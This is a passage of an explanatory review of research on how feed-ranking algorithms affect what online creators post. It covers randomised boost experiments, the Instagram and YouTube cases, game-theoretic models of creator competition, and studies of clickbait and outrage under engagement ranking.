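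The outlets' motives are also unclear. At the start of the period, picture posts drew about twice as many likes and comments as video posts. The new ranking narrowed the gap, but picture posts still drew about 1.7 times as many at the end. An outlet that only wanted the most likes and comments per post would have kept to pictures. The eight outlets may have wanted views, which the engagement figures leave out, or younger readers, whom video attracted. They may also have believed Instagram's claim that video was the future.

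The main weakness of Bauer and Soulié's study is that it has no comparison group. Every outlet went through the change, so they can only compare each one before and after. They argue that the timing of the announcement had nothing to do with French news, and that engagement with the outlets' videos had not been catching up with engagement with their pictures beforehand. Both points help, but a group of similar outlets that posted the same material to a platform with a stable ranking would have helped more, as it did in Chiou and Tucker's study of Facebook traffic.

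### An advertising rule that changed what people made

The best evidence of a large, well-measured change in the kind of content people make concerns payment. Many creators learned of YouTube's ten-minute rule for extra ad breaks only in November 2015, when a new tool for placing ads made it obvious. *Advertising and Content Differentiation* (Kerkhof, 2024) uses this moment to study more than 15,000 German YouTubers and over a million of their videos.

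People who care most about money might both lengthen their videos and change their subjects, so comparing creators who then made more videos of ten minutes or longer with creators who didn't could be misleading. Kerkhof therefore predicted who would lengthen their videos from how long their typical video had been before November 2015. A creator who usually made nine-minute videos could reach ten minutes much more easily than one who made three-minute videos, and neither had chosen their usual length with the rule in mind.

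The opportunity to show more ads made creators about 20 percentage points less likely to make mainstream content, the kinds of video that attract the most views. This roughly halved the probability. Kerkhof argues that viewers dislike ads and can easily leave a mainstream video for a similar one with fewer interruptions, while a creator in a niche has fewer rivals and can show more ads without losing as many viewers. The effect came from creators with at least 1,000 subscribers, who had more money to gain.

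Payments can push creators towards mainstream subjects as well as niches. Kerkhof cites a study of a Chinese platform where bloggers moved towards mainstream subjects after it began to share advertising revenue with them. The ads there did not interrupt readers, so bloggers could seek the largest audience without the ads driving it away.

YouTube did not change its ranking in November 2015 as part of this, so Kerkhof's result is a reason for caution about studies that attribute every change in content to ranking. If YouTube had adjusted its recommendations in the same month, someone looking only at a chart of video subjects might have attributed the change to the algorithm. It is also possible to underestimate the ranking's effect. Because YouTube ranked videos by watch time, creators who made longer videos to carry ads may also have gained recommendations, and some of the 20 points could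 reflect the effect of ranking on longer videos.

### Would creators have followed the audience anyway?

Creators tried to please their audiences long before recommender systems existed. Kerkhof mentions economic models from as early as 1952 that predicted advertising-funded media would converge on the most popular material. Munger, in *On Social Media, Demand Slopes Upwards*, describes social media as a market of producers and consumers in which attention plays the role that prices play elsewhere. Munger and Joseph Phillips had earlier applied this kind of reasoning to right-wing politics on YouTube, arguing that such channels grew mainly because many viewers wanted them and YouTube made it cheap to publish video, with recommendations playing a smaller part.

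On this view, creators would make much the same things under any ranking, because they follow demand and the ranker only passes it on. Research on Wikipedia, cited by Srinivasan, offers evidence that creators respond to an audience even without a ranker. It found that when people in mainland China lost access to the site, contributors elsewhere lost readers and wrote less, though no feed was involved.

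The randomised experiments rule out the strongest version of this argument. Boosted and unboosted Twitter users faced the same public, with the same tastes, in the same two weeks, and so did the small creators on the Asian platform. Differences in audience demand therefore can't explain why the boosted groups posted more. The ranking caused the increase by giving them a larger share of the available attention. But the increase was small, as someone who thinks demand matters most would expect.

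It is harder to tell whether demand can explain changes in the kind of content. In the Instagram case, users' protests suggest that the platform was pushing video on people who had come for pictures, and engagement with the French outlets' videos had not been rising beforehand relative to engagement with their pictures. But Mosseri said that people increasingly preferred video, and TikTok's success gave his claim some support. If tastes were shifting anyway, the outlets might have made more video a little later without any push from the ranking. Bauer and Soulié's data can't show whether they would have, or how much later.

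Different viewers also want different things, and the ranking determines whose wishes are reflected in creators' view counts, so the audience's wishes are not something fixed that the ranking passes on. A second experiment by Hu and colleagues illustrates this, although it measured what people watched, not what creators made. For ten days in December 2022, the platform removed half of small creators' videos from the pool that could be recommended to 4.5 million viewers. On average, these viewers watched 0.33% more than a control group. But the most active viewers, who made up only 1.8% of viewers and did 42% of the watching, watched slightly less and saw fewer categories of video.

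The two groups of viewers wanted different things. A platform that ranks to please occasional viewers would give small creators less exposure than one that ranks to please regular viewers, but both could truthfully say that they give people what they want. The two rankings would give creators different incentives, just as ranking by likes or by comments did in the example of the explainer and the provocation.

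Ranking does have a limit, as Munger and Phillips's argument implies. A ranker can't make a kind of post successful if nobody reacts to it, and creators won't keep making something that no audience rewards. Within that limit, several mixes of content may satisfy an audience equally well by some measure, and the ranking can affect which of them creators produce. Experiments so far have shown that ranking affects the number of posts creators make. The causal evidence on the posts' subject, tone and format consists of one before-and-after study of twenty outlets and one study of a payment rule.

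In the table, a dash means that the study's main results don't cover the point.

| Study | What changed | Amount | Kind | Entry or exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mummalaneni and colleagues | Twitter boosted random users' tweets | Up 1.7% on average, with a few strong responders | – | – |
| Hu and colleagues | A video platform boosted random small creators | Up 5.87% | Like and comment rates steady; subjects not measured | May be part of the rise in amount |
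| Srinivasan | Random Reddit users received extra comments | Up 15% with three comments, no change with six | – | With three comments, users were more likely to post again |
| Zeng and colleagues | Some stars disappeared from random users' feeds | Up 2.71% | Engagement per video steady; subjects not measured | – |
| Bauer and Soulié | Instagram promoted video to everyone | Pictures steady, videos nearly doubled | Video share up about five percentage points, without a comparison group | – |
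| Kerkhof | YouTube made an advertising rule more visible; no ranking change | – | Mainstream content down about 20 percentage points | – |

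## What does competition for recommendations lead creators to make?

Most research on what content a ranking encourages uses game theory rather than experiments. In these models, each creator chooses what to make, and the ranker determines which viewers see whose work. A creator's payoff is the exposure they receive minus the cost of making the item. An equilibrium is a state in which no creator can increase their payoff by changing only their own content.

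### Two creators and one audience

Suppose two creators each make one item and compete for one audience, whose attention is worth 1 to whoever gets it. Quality means effort that makes an item better for the viewer. An item of quality q costs q^β to make, so doubling quality doubles the cost if β is 1 and quadruples it if β is 2. The ranker shows the audience the better item, or picks one at random if they are equally good.

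The creators can't settle on fixed levels of quality. If each makes an item of quality 0.5, either can win the whole audience by making a slightly better one. If one creator is clearly ahead, they can save money by lowering their quality until they are only just ahead. If both reach quality 1, each pays 1 for an even chance of winning 1, and would do better to make nothing.

There is an equilibrium if creators vary their quality unpredictably. Let F(q) be the probability that a creator's item has quality q or less. A rival who makes an item of quality q wins with probability F(q), so the rival's expected profit is

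F(q) − q^β

Creators only mix between equally profitable options, so this expression must have the same value for every quality in use. The lowest quality in use practically never wins, so creators would choose it only if it cost nothing. It must therefore be 0 and earn a profit of 0, so expected profit is 0 at every quality in use. This gives F(q) = q^β for qualities between 0 and 1. No creator chooses a quality above 1, because the item would cost more than the audience is worth.

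The average quality is β/(β + 1), or two-thirds when β is 2. The audience sees only the better of the two items, whose average quality is 0.8. Each creator wins half the time and spends 0.5 on average, so together they spend on average what the audience is worth.

More competition makes the average item worse. *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems* (Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt, 2022) gives the cumulative distribution of quality for any number of creators P as F(q) = q^(β/(P−1)), for an audience worth 1. With β at 2, going from two creators to ten lowers average quality from 0.67 to 0.18, because most creators put in little effort when their chance of winning is small. The average quality of the item that viewers see also falls, from 0.80 to 0.69.

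Economists have studied contests like this since the early 1980s, with sports tournaments and research prizes in mind. Golrezaei, Hajiaghayi and Shin (2026) extend the theory to recommender systems in *Optimal Contest Beyond Convexity*. They prove that creators never settle on fixed qualities if the ranker gives some ranks more exposure than others, and that there is exactly one equilibrium in which all creators randomise their quality in the same way. Giving all the exposure to the best item maximises the quality that viewers see, but when β is above 1 and there are at least three creators, it doesn't maximise the average quality of what creators make.

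The randomness can represent a population of creators who make different choices without knowing in advance whom they will compete against, even though real creators don't choose their effort at random. On this reading, identical creators can respond differently to the same ranking without any of them making a mistake. This might partly explain why only eight of the twenty French outlets on Instagram moved towards video, although their costs and readers probably differed too.

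### Genre and quality

Users in the simple contest all want the same thing. Jagadeesan and co-authors allow for different tastes by describing each user and each item with a vector, a list of non-negative numbers. If the numbers stand for comedy and drama, a user's vector records how much they care about each, and an item's vector records how much of each it offers. The item's value to the user is the inner product of the two vectors, found by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. For a user who cares only about comedy, with vector (1, 0), an item with vector (0.6, 0.8) is worth 0.6.

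The ranker shows each user the item whose vector has the largest inner product with the user's vector. Many real recommenders learn such vectors from ratings, a technique called matrix factorisation, though the learned dimensions seldom match a clear category such as "comedy".

An item's vector can be drawn as an arrow whose direction is the item's genre and whose length is its quality. The items (0.3, 0.4) and (0.6, 0.8) belong to the same genre, but the second is twice as good. A longer arrow appeals more to everyone, while turning the arrow towards one user can turn it away from another. The creator earns 1 for each user who sees the item, and making the item costs the arrow's length raised to the power β.

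If all users have the same tastes, every creator picks the same genre and the model reduces to the one-audience contest. If tastes differ, creators may all choose a compromise genre, or they may specialise. Jagadeesan and colleagues define specialisation as an equilibrium with more than one genre.

### When it pays to specialise

Suppose one user cares only about comedy and another only about drama, so their tastes are perpendicular. A single item with vector (a, a) gives each of them value a. Its length is √2·a by Pythagoras's theorem, so it costs 2^(β/2)·a^β to make. Two separate items, (a, 0) and (0, a), give each user the same value and cost 2·a^β in total.

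| β | One item for both users | Two separate items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.41·a | 2·a |
| 2 | 2·a² | 2·a² |
| 4 | 4·a⁴ | 2·a⁴ |

The combined item costs less to make than the separate items when β is below 2, and more when β is above 2. The threshold in the paper is also 2. Every creator makes items that are half comedy and half drama when β is below it, and creators specialise when β is above it.

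The comparison of costs is only an intuition, because no creator in the model makes two items and it leaves out competition. It is more telling to ask what one creator could gain by leaving the crowd. Suppose everyone else makes half-and-half items. Competition within that genre brings profit down to zero, as in the one-audience contest, so an item of length r must win each of the two users with probability r^β/2. Now one creator makes a pure comedy of length t. To the comedy fan it is worth as much as a half-and-half item of length √2·t, so it wins that fan with probability (√2·t)^β/2, as long as t is small enough for this to be less than 1. It never wins the drama fan. After subtracting the cost, the creator's expected profit is

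(2^(β/2 − 1) − 1)·t^β

This is positive exactly when β is above 2. The formula does not include the number of creators, and Jagadeesan and colleagues find that this number doesn't affect the threshold in general either.

The proof has to cover any number of users, every genre that creators might share and every way a creator could leave it. It uses duality, a method from optimisation theory that compares two versions of a problem, with the choices made in opposite orders. In one version, somebody picks a shared genre and a creator then looks for the most profitable way to leave it. A shared genre can be an equilibrium only if both versions give the same answer.

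Each item of length 1 has a list of the values it gives the users, with each value raised to the power β. Multiplying the numbers in a list gives its product. Creators specialise if some average of several items' lists has a larger product than any single item's list. For the comedy and drama fans, the best single item is half comedy and half drama, and its product is 2^(−β). A pure comedy's list is (1, 0) and a pure drama's is (0, 1), so their average is (½, ½), whose product is ¼. This is larger than 2^(−β) when β exceeds 2, so creators specialise above that value.

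Most people's tastes overlap, which makes it easier to produce one item for everybody. For two equally large groups whose tastes differ by an angle θ, the threshold is 2/(1 − cos θ), which is 2 at 90 degrees, 4 at 60 degrees and about 15 at 30 degrees.

The threshold also depends on how the costs of different attributes combine. If an item's cost depended only on its strongest attribute, a creator could add equally good drama to a comedy at no extra cost, and nobody would ever specialise. If the cost depended on the sum of the attributes, combining them would save nothing, and creators serving perpendicular tastes would specialise as soon as β exceeded 1.

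Jagadeesan and colleagues estimated the threshold from MovieLens, a set of 100,000 ratings that 943 people gave to 1,682 films. Their estimate generally fell as they used more dimensions to describe tastes, because extra dimensions capture more of the differences between users. An engineer who adds dimensions to make predictions more accurate could therefore also encourage creators to specialise. But film ratings contain no information about what films cost to make, so we can't use them to work out which side of the threshold film-makers are on.

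### More genres, and some profit

When creators all work in one genre, they choose the genre that maximises the product of the values users get from it. This genre is a compromise between users' tastes, and every user gets some value from it, because the product would be zero if any user got none.

Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, two groups of viewers must lead to infinitely many genres once β passes the threshold. With two creators and two users whose tastes are perpendicular, there is an equilibrium in which both creators draw their items at random from a quarter-circle that runs from pure comedy to pure drama. An even mixture is the most likely choice. Neither creator knows what the other will make, so items with some appeal to both users are often worth making. Creators can therefore "specialise" in the paper's sense and still make a lot of content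 that mixes comedy and drama.

The number of genres falls to two only in the limit of infinitely many creators. If the two groups' tastes are perpendicular, the two genres are pure comedy and pure drama. If their tastes are closer together, each genre is aimed mainly at one group but partly at the other.

Specialising can also let creators make a profit, which is always zero when they share a genre. In the example with two creators and perpendicular tastes, each makes an expected profit of 1 − 2/β once β is above 2. At β = 4, the profit is 0.5, because each creator wins one of the two users on average and spends only 0.5. They spend less because a rival who has made something different is less of a threat. As more creators arrive, the profit per creator shrinks towards zero, since they share a fixed number of users.

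Jagadeesan and colleagues do not settle whether viewers gain from specialisation, but in this example viewers can lose. At β = 4, the formulas imply that each viewer gets an average value of 0.67 under specialisation. If both creators had to make half-and-half items, they would compete harder and each viewer would get 0.75. Viewers do better under specialisation only when β is above about 20.

### Adding randomness to the ranking

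The ranker in these models always picks the best match, but real feeds spread exposure more widely. People scroll past the top item, and platforms show some items at random to find out who likes them, a practice engineers call exploration.

*Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms* (Hron, Krauth and colleagues, 2022) studies exposure games, in which a setting called the temperature controls how widely exposure spreads. If one item scores 0.9 with a user and another scores 0.6, the better match gets about 95% of the exposure at a temperature of 0.1 and 57% at a temperature of 1. All items are vectors of length 1, so creators choose only a genre, and the model does not include quality or cost.

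A high temperature pushes creators towards the same content. Exposure is spread almost evenly, so a slightly better match with any user brings about the same small gain, and every creator does best by matching users' average taste. At low temperatures, a creator who serves a niche well gets nearly all of that niche's attention. In some of the paper's examples, creators make content that falls between their own audience's tastes and the nearest rival's content, to avoid losing that audience.

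Over time, exploration gives creators less reason to make niche items, although it is commonly expected to help unusual content. It gives a niche item more exposure today, but it also shows the item to people who don't want it and shows the niche audience other things. Hron and colleagues searched for equilibria with 10 and 100 simulated creators, using vectors learned from MovieLens and the music site LastFM. Creators had already converged on the same kind of content at a temperature of 1.

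Other technical choices affect whether creators can settle on what to make. Some matrix factorisation methods allow negative numbers, while others don't. With two creators, two dimensions, no negative numbers and no randomness, there is always an equilibrium in which each creator makes one fixed item. The game is then equivalent to Harold Hotelling's 1929 model of two sellers choosing where to stand along a street, in which both end up side by side in the middle. If the engineers allow negative numbers or add a third dimension, such an equilibrium may not exist, and creators might keep changing their content in response to each other indefinitely.

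### Rewarding engagement as well as exposure

*Producers Equilibria and Dynamics in Engagement-Driven Recommender Systems* (Acharya, Vangala and colleagues, 2024) assumes that creators want engagement, which depends on how many people see an item and how well it suits those people. Each creator divides a fixed budget of effort among the features that users care about. At any equilibrium, each creator puts the whole budget into one feature. Concentrating effort brings more engagement than spreading it because a better match makes the ranker more likely to show the item and makes the people who see it engage more. The proof assumes that every user has at least a little interest in every feature. For rankers that use a temperature, it also requires enough competing creators.

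Creators who each choose one feature might still all choose the same one. Acharya and colleagues first examine a case where the ranker shows items in proportion to how well they match the user, and each user cares about only one feature. Creators then divide roughly in proportion to the size of each audience. Suppose 600 users want cooking, 300 want football and 100 want chess. Of ten creators, six make cooking videos, three cover football and one covers chess, so each gets 100 users on average. A cooking creator who switched to football would share 300 users with three others and get only 75.

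The researchers computed equilibria for more realistic tastes, using MovieLens data. With 100 creators and a temperature of 100, every creator targeted the most popular feature. Creators spread out more as the temperature fell, and both creators and users were best off at the lowest temperature tested, 0.01.

### Sameness or variety

The models give different answers to whether competition for recommendations makes content more alike.

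| Model | What creators choose | How the ranker assigns exposure | What they make |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jagadeesan and colleagues | Genre and quality, at a cost | Best match gets everything | One genre below the threshold for β, many above it |
| Hron and colleagues | Genre only | Best match favoured, with adjustable randomness | Near-average content with high randomness; niches or constant change with low |
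| Acharya and colleagues | How to divide a fixed budget among features | In proportion to the match, or with adjustable randomness | One feature each; different features unless randomness is high |

Hron's and Acharya's groups agree that randomness encourages sameness, but creators converge on a blend that matches the average taste in Hron's model and on the single most popular feature in Acharya's. The results differ because the two models limit what a creator can make in different ways. Hron and colleagues fix the length of an item's vector, so an even mixture of comedy and drama offers 0.71 of each. Acharya and colleagues fix the sum of its numbers, so the same mixture offers only 0.5 of each. When exposure hardly depends on how well an item matches a user's taste, creators want the highest average appeal. A blend achieves this in Hron's model because mixing features raises their total,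 but in Acharya's model mixing leaves the total unchanged, so creators do best with the most popular feature alone.

The effort of mixing also determines whether creators converge in Jagadeesan and colleagues' model, whose ranker has no randomness. Convergence on a real platform should therefore depend both on how strongly the ranker favours the best match and on how much effort it takes to please several audiences with one item. Adding jokes to a recipe video takes a cook almost no extra effort, but a chess lesson that also works for football fans would be much harder to make.

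Research on web search supports the prediction that competition makes content more alike, at least when everybody competes for the same query. *Stability in Competitive Search with Results Diversification* (Reinman, Tennenholtz and colleagues, 2026) cites theoretical and empirical work showing that publishers tend to imitate documents that ranked highly in the past. Video makers copy popular videos for much the same reason. A search engine can weaken this tendency by favouring results that differ from those ranked above them.

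But Reinman and colleagues show that variety obtained this way may not be stable. They analysed two common methods of diversifying results and found that either may lack an equilibrium, so publishers could keep rewriting their pages to improve their rank. They also propose ranking methods that diversify results and guarantee an equilibrium, an example of designing a ranker around creators' incentives.

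### How far the models apply to real creators

Jagadeesan and colleagues allow each creator one item, while a real channel may upload every week. A creator who could make two items might make one for comedy fans and another for drama fans, and the cost comparison above would then apply directly. Hron and colleagues suggest that a creator's random mixture can represent several items, with time and money divided among them. But creators don't choose how much to post in any of these models, and that is what the experiments on Twitter and the Asian video platforms measured, so those experiments provide little evidence about whether the models are right.

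The models also assume that anything that raises an item's score makes it better for the viewer, so they leave out clickbait and other ways of gaming the score. Hron's group treats the total amount of attention as fixed, although platforms work hard to increase it.

Jagadeesan and colleagues assume that the platform has perfect information about everyone's tastes. *Lower Bias, Higher Welfare* (2025) instead models creators competing on a platform that estimates tastes from noisy ratings. Errors in those estimates could affect what creators make as well as what the platform recommends, because creators would cater to the estimated tastes rather than people's actual ones.

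In the models, creators also understand how the ranker works and can choose an item's vector exactly. Hron and colleagues call this full control perhaps their least realistic assumption, since a video maker can change the script but can't see how that changes the video's vector. They argue that successful YouTubers get reasonably close by trial and error, helped by detailed statistics and a strong financial motive. That is more plausible for a professional channel than for most people who post on Twitter.

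People don't always play the equilibrium, even with clear rules and real money. The one-audience contest is a type of all-pay auction, in which everyone pays their bid and only the highest bidder gets the prize. *Feedback in Dynamic Contests* (Goel, Yan and Zeidel, 2025) tested a two-stage, two-player version in an experiment. In theory, both players expect zero profit and their bids add up to the value of the prize on average, but the participants' bidding departed from the equilibrium.

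Some researchers therefore assume only that creators learn from experience. *How Bad is Top-K Recommendation under Competing Content Creators?* (2023) models creators who try something, see how it does and adjust. Over time, they do about as well on average as if they had always made the single choice that looks best in hindsight, a property known as "no regret". This is a weaker requirement than equilibrium, and the analysis works even where no equilibrium in fixed content exists.

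Whether such learning leads to an equilibrium depends on the ranking. Madmon, Pipano and colleagues (2024), in *On the Convergence of No-Regret Dynamics in Information Retrieval Games*, study rankers that turn each item's distance from what the user wants into a score and divide exposure in proportion to the scores. They prove that no-regret learning always converges if the score falls slowly at first and then faster as the distance grows. However, this convergence applies to the average of everything a creator has made so far, so the latest video may still differ from the equilibrium. The model also assumes that creators learn precisely after each round how a small change to their content would have altered their payoff, which is far more than YouTube Analytics tells them.

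Acharya and colleagues simulated creators taking turns to switch to their best option, to test whether they would settle at a point where nobody wanted to change. At temperatures of 0.1 and above, all 360 runs on MovieLens data settled. When the ranker showed each user only the best match, 269 did. Greedier rankings gave users better matches but made creators less likely to settle.

A round of such a simulation doesn't correspond to a fixed length of real time. Real creators can be slow to respond, as the French outlets were in moving to video. If a platform changes its ranking faster than creators can adapt, they may never reach equilibrium under any one version.

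## When does ranking by engagement reward clickbait, and when quality?

In the contests described so far, anything that raised an item's score also made it better for the viewer. BuzzFeed complained to Facebook that this isn't always true. Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, model creators who can raise measured engagement by investing in quality, which viewers like, or by using gaming tricks, which make the item worse for the viewer.

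Which tricks work depends on what the platform counts. Ranking by clicks rewards misleading titles and thumbnails, while ranking by watch time rewards "moreish" videos, which keep people watching after they have stopped enjoying themselves. If a platform counts all retweets alike, a creator can earn them with careful work that people pass on, or with an offensive remark that people quote to attack it. The same item can contain both quality and tricks, like a well-researched video with a lurid title.

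Immorlica and colleagues assume that creators can raise engagement with less effort through tricks than through quality. Changing a few words can make a tweet more sensational, while checking its facts may take hours. But viewers limit the use of tricks by skipping any item that is worth less to them than whatever else they could be doing, which the model values at zero.

### Two creators who can use tricks

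Suppose, as before, that two creators each make one item for an audience worth 1. An item with quality q and tricks g produces engagement of q + g and is worth q − g to the viewer. The quality costs its creator q and the tricks cost γg, where γ is less than 1. The ranker leaves out any item the viewer would skip, then shows the most engaging one left.

A creator could get engagement of 1 from quality alone, at a cost of 1. Replacing half of the quality with tricks lowers the cost to (1 + γ)/2. Replacing more than half would make the item worth less than zero to the viewer, who would skip it. Each creator therefore minimizes the cost of any level of engagement by using equal amounts of quality and tricks (g = q). As a result, better items also contain more tricks, and the viewer gains nothing from any item.

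The creators still have to choose how much of this mixture to make. An item of quality q now costs (1 + γ)q, and the reasoning from the one-audience contest gives F(q) = (1 + γ)q. Quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1/(1 + γ). The better of two draws from an even spread averages two-thirds of the maximum, so the mean quality of the winning item is

2 / (3(1 + γ))

Quality is 0.67 when tricks are free and 0.44 when γ, the cost of tricks, is 0.5, so making tricks more expensive lowers quality. On average, the two creators together spend as much as the audience is worth. A creator who drops the tricks loses to a rival who keeps them, so both keep spending money on tricks, which leaves less for quality.

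| Cost of tricks (γ) | Mean quality of the winning item | Mean tricks | Viewer's mean gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0 |
| Just below 1 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Above 1 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 |

The last row falls outside the paper's assumptions. Once tricks take more effort than quality for the same engagement, creators stop using them and compete on quality alone. In this model, a platform can therefore lower quality by making tricks somewhat harder, but it eliminates tricks if it makes them harder than quality.

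### Worse than choosing at random

Now suppose that an item made with no effort is worth 1 to the viewer instead of nothing, as an unedited clip of a good musician practising might be, and that tricks take no effort. The viewer gets 1 + q − g and will put up with tricks until g reaches 1 + q, so both creators go to that limit. The mean quality of the winning item is still 0.67, but the tricks cancel out all of its value and the viewer again gains zero.

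If the platform recommended one of the two items at random, neither quality nor tricks would bring a creator more exposure, so creators would make no effort. If they also skipped the tricks, the viewer would get 1. Ranking by quality would do better than both random recommendation and ranking by engagement, giving the viewer 1.67 on average.

When γ is 0.5, the paper's equilibrium formulas imply that average quality falls from 0.67 to 0.14. But the viewer's average gain rises from 0 to 0.08, because creators of less engaging items no longer use as many tricks as viewers would tolerate. So even in the model, raising quality is a different goal from making viewers happier.

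This weakens Immorlica and colleagues' suggestion that a platform could improve the quality people consume by publishing its ranking formula, which would reduce the effort creators spend working out how to game it. In this example, quality would rise if tricks took less effort, but viewers would be slightly worse off. The Knight Institute's concern that publication helps people game the ranking would still apply to what X has done.

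### How general the results are

The link between quality and tricks holds beyond the simple formulas above. Immorlica and colleagues prove that when viewers are alike and tricks take effort or money, an item with more tricks than another never has lower quality at equilibrium. This is true for any number of creators and a wide range of production costs and viewer tastes. If viewers differ in how many tricks they tolerate, the pattern still holds among creators who aim at the same kind of viewer. It may not hold across all creators, because an item for tolerant viewers can have many tricks and little quality.

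The result about costlier tricks is narrower because its proof, though it covers any number of creators, assumes that viewers are alike and that engagement, cost and viewer utility follow linear formulas like those above. Under the same assumptions, viewers get the same quality from engagement ranking as from quality ranking only if tricks are free.

When all viewers are alike, random recommendation is better for them than engagement ranking whenever content made without effort is worth more than zero. If it is worth zero or less, viewers gain nothing under either system. When viewers differ, either system can be better for them. In the paper's examples with two kinds of viewer, engagement ranking can be better when both have fairly similar tolerance for tricks. The more tolerant viewer then sometimes benefits because a creator limited the tricks to keep stricter viewers.

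The paper also finds that differences between viewers can cause engagement ranking to produce less total engagement than ranking by quality. For any pool of content, engagement ranking picks the most engaging items that viewers will accept, so the loss must come from what creators make.

Suppose that effortless content is worth 1 and tricks take no effort. Half the audience will accept practically no tricks. The other half will accept some, but dislikes a unit of tricks twice as much as it likes a unit of quality. A creator who adds enough tricks to win the tolerant half loses the strict half. At equilibrium, each of the two creators is equally likely to aim at either half. As with the specialised creators in the previous section, rivals who aim at different viewers compete less fiercely, so both put less effort into quality. A quarter of the time, neither creator makes anything that the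 strict viewers will accept.

In this example, the paper's formulas imply mean engagement of 0.41 under engagement ranking. If the platform ranked by quality, tricks would bring no exposure, one item could win the whole audience, and mean engagement would be 0.67. Viewers' mean consumption of quality would also be 0.67, compared with 0.20 under engagement ranking.

Immorlica and colleagues prove the result for audiences with many different levels of tolerance, and their numerical estimates suggest that two levels are enough. But if viewers are all alike, engagement ranking produces at least as much engagement as quality ranking. A platform that wants engagement would therefore need to know how much its viewers differ to choose between the two rankings.

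### Angry tweets and likes

Immorlica and colleagues looked for the link between quality and tricks in Twitter data from an audit described in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023). Users rated how angry each tweet's author seemed, and Immorlica's group treated anger as the trick and the number of likes as quality.

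Angrier tweets tended to have more likes, but the relationship was weak. On a scale where 1 would mean that the angriest tweets were always the most liked, the correlation was 0.131 in users' engagement-ranked feeds and 0.086 in their chronological ones. For political tweets, it was 0.092 in the ranked feeds and 0.138 in the chronological ones. For other tweets, it was 0.048 and practically zero.

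In the ranked feed, the correlation is higher for all tweets together than for political or non-political tweets separately. Some of it is therefore probably due to political tweets being both angrier and more liked than non-political ones.

Likes are also a poor measure of quality in this test, because they are a form of engagement, which tricks are supposed to raise. If anger attracts likes, angry tweets will get more of them even when they are no better than other tweets, so the same correlation could appear even if nobody invested in quality. The data count against the idea that anger and popularity are opposites, but they can't confirm that angry tweets are better made or that the ranking led people to write them that way. A stronger test would use a measure of quality that anger can't inflate, such as accuracy, and check whether quality and anger moved together after the ranking changed.

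### What engagement ranking favours

The audit itself is better evidence of which existing posts engagement ranking selects. In February 2023, Milli and colleagues collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 American users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts they followed. The users then answered questions about each tweet, in random order.

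The tweets the algorithm selected expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents (by 0.24). Among political tweets, the difference in anger was 0.75 standard deviations. Users said the algorithm's selection made them feel worse about their political opponents.

When asked whether they wanted to see tweets like these, users rated the algorithm's selection slightly higher overall than the chronological feed's, by 0.06 standard deviations. But they rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations lower than the chronological feed's, so political anger looks more like clickbait than quality. Twitter already ranked by engagement when people wrote both sets of tweets, so the comparison can't show how the ranking had changed what they wrote.

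Milli and colleagues also re-ranked each user's tweets by what the user said they wanted to see. The re-ranked feed was less angry and less partisan. But hostility towards the user's opponents was about as common as in the engagement feed, and most of the reduction came from removing hostility towards the user's own side. People may value content that is bad for their relations with others, and such content would count as quality under the model's measure of viewer utility. However, there were only about twenty tweets per user to choose from, so there may have been few civil ones from the other side.

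*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) found a wider gap among young adults, who said they preferred high-quality news sources but showed no such preference in what they engaged with. The feeds they put together themselves were less similar to an engagement-maximising feed than randomly ordered feeds were. This resembles the model's comparison with random recommendation, but the reason is different because the study used a fixed pool of posts, so creators could not respond.

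*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), a randomised study of X in 2023, compared the posts users would see in the chronological and algorithmic feeds. News outlets supplied 27% of posts in the chronological feed and 11% in the algorithmic one. The share from political activists rose from 22% to 27%, and the share from entertainment accounts from 42% to 52%. Posts in the algorithmic feed had nearly five times as many likes on average, although some posts had collected those likes because the algorithm had shown them widely.

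A creator who noticed these differences would have reason to make entertainment or activism and less reason to report news. Viewers wouldn't necessarily be worse off, because entertainment can be what they want. Users who switched from the chronological to the algorithmic feed became more engaged with X. Their views on several political issues became more conservative, but their hostility towards the other party did not measurably change.

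It can be hard to distinguish clickbait from posts people enjoy, because a click on the comments doesn't show whether the reader was amused or appalled. In *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) showed posts to 4,120 people in a survey experiment. Those who saw more toxic posts were 6.1 percentage points more likely to click through to the comments, an increase of 18%. There was some evidence that people wanted more money to read further posts like a hateful one than to read neutral ones. There was no such difference for a profane post, which people found more entertaining than a similar post without the swearing.

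Anger also doesn't increase sharing equally in every subject. *The Impact of Blame Attribution on Moral Contagion in Controversial Events* reviews research in which negative emotion more reliably increases sharing in politics, while positive stories tend to spread further in news. A sports channel or a cookery account may gain little from outrage, and a ranking that rewards outrage in politics might reward something harmless in sports or cookery.

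### Do creators learn to express outrage?

The model assumes that creators already know what brings engagement, but in practice they have to learn it. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues studied this learning in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks*. They trained a classifier to recognise moral outrage and applied it to 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. When the likes and shares for a user's outraged tweets doubled, the user expressed 2% to 3% more outrage on the next day they tweeted. The estimate adjusts for how much people tweeted and for the feedback on their other tweets.

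The effect is small, about the same size as the effects of extra attention on how many posts people write. It could build up if the feedback continued, but we can't tell from a one-day response by how much. A scandal that lasts several days could also lead to both more likes for outrage and more outrage the next day, although the results held up when Brady and colleagues allowed for events on particular days.

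Their two experiments avoid this problem. In each, 120 people used a simulated Twitter, where they had an incentive to collect likes and chose 30 times between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one. In the first experiment, outraged tweets earned more likes on average, and participants chose them more often over time. In the second, some participants got more likes for neutral tweets instead, and they learned to choose those.

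The experiments show that feedback can change the tone people choose, but under artificial conditions. Participants picked from ready-made tweets and knew that likes were the goal. On a real platform, people also have opinions and reputations. They can also copy others. In the experiments, participants who had first scrolled through a feed full of outrage were more likely to start with an outraged tweet. On Twitter itself, users in more ideologically extreme networks expressed more outrage but responded less to feedback, perhaps because they had already learned what was normal there.

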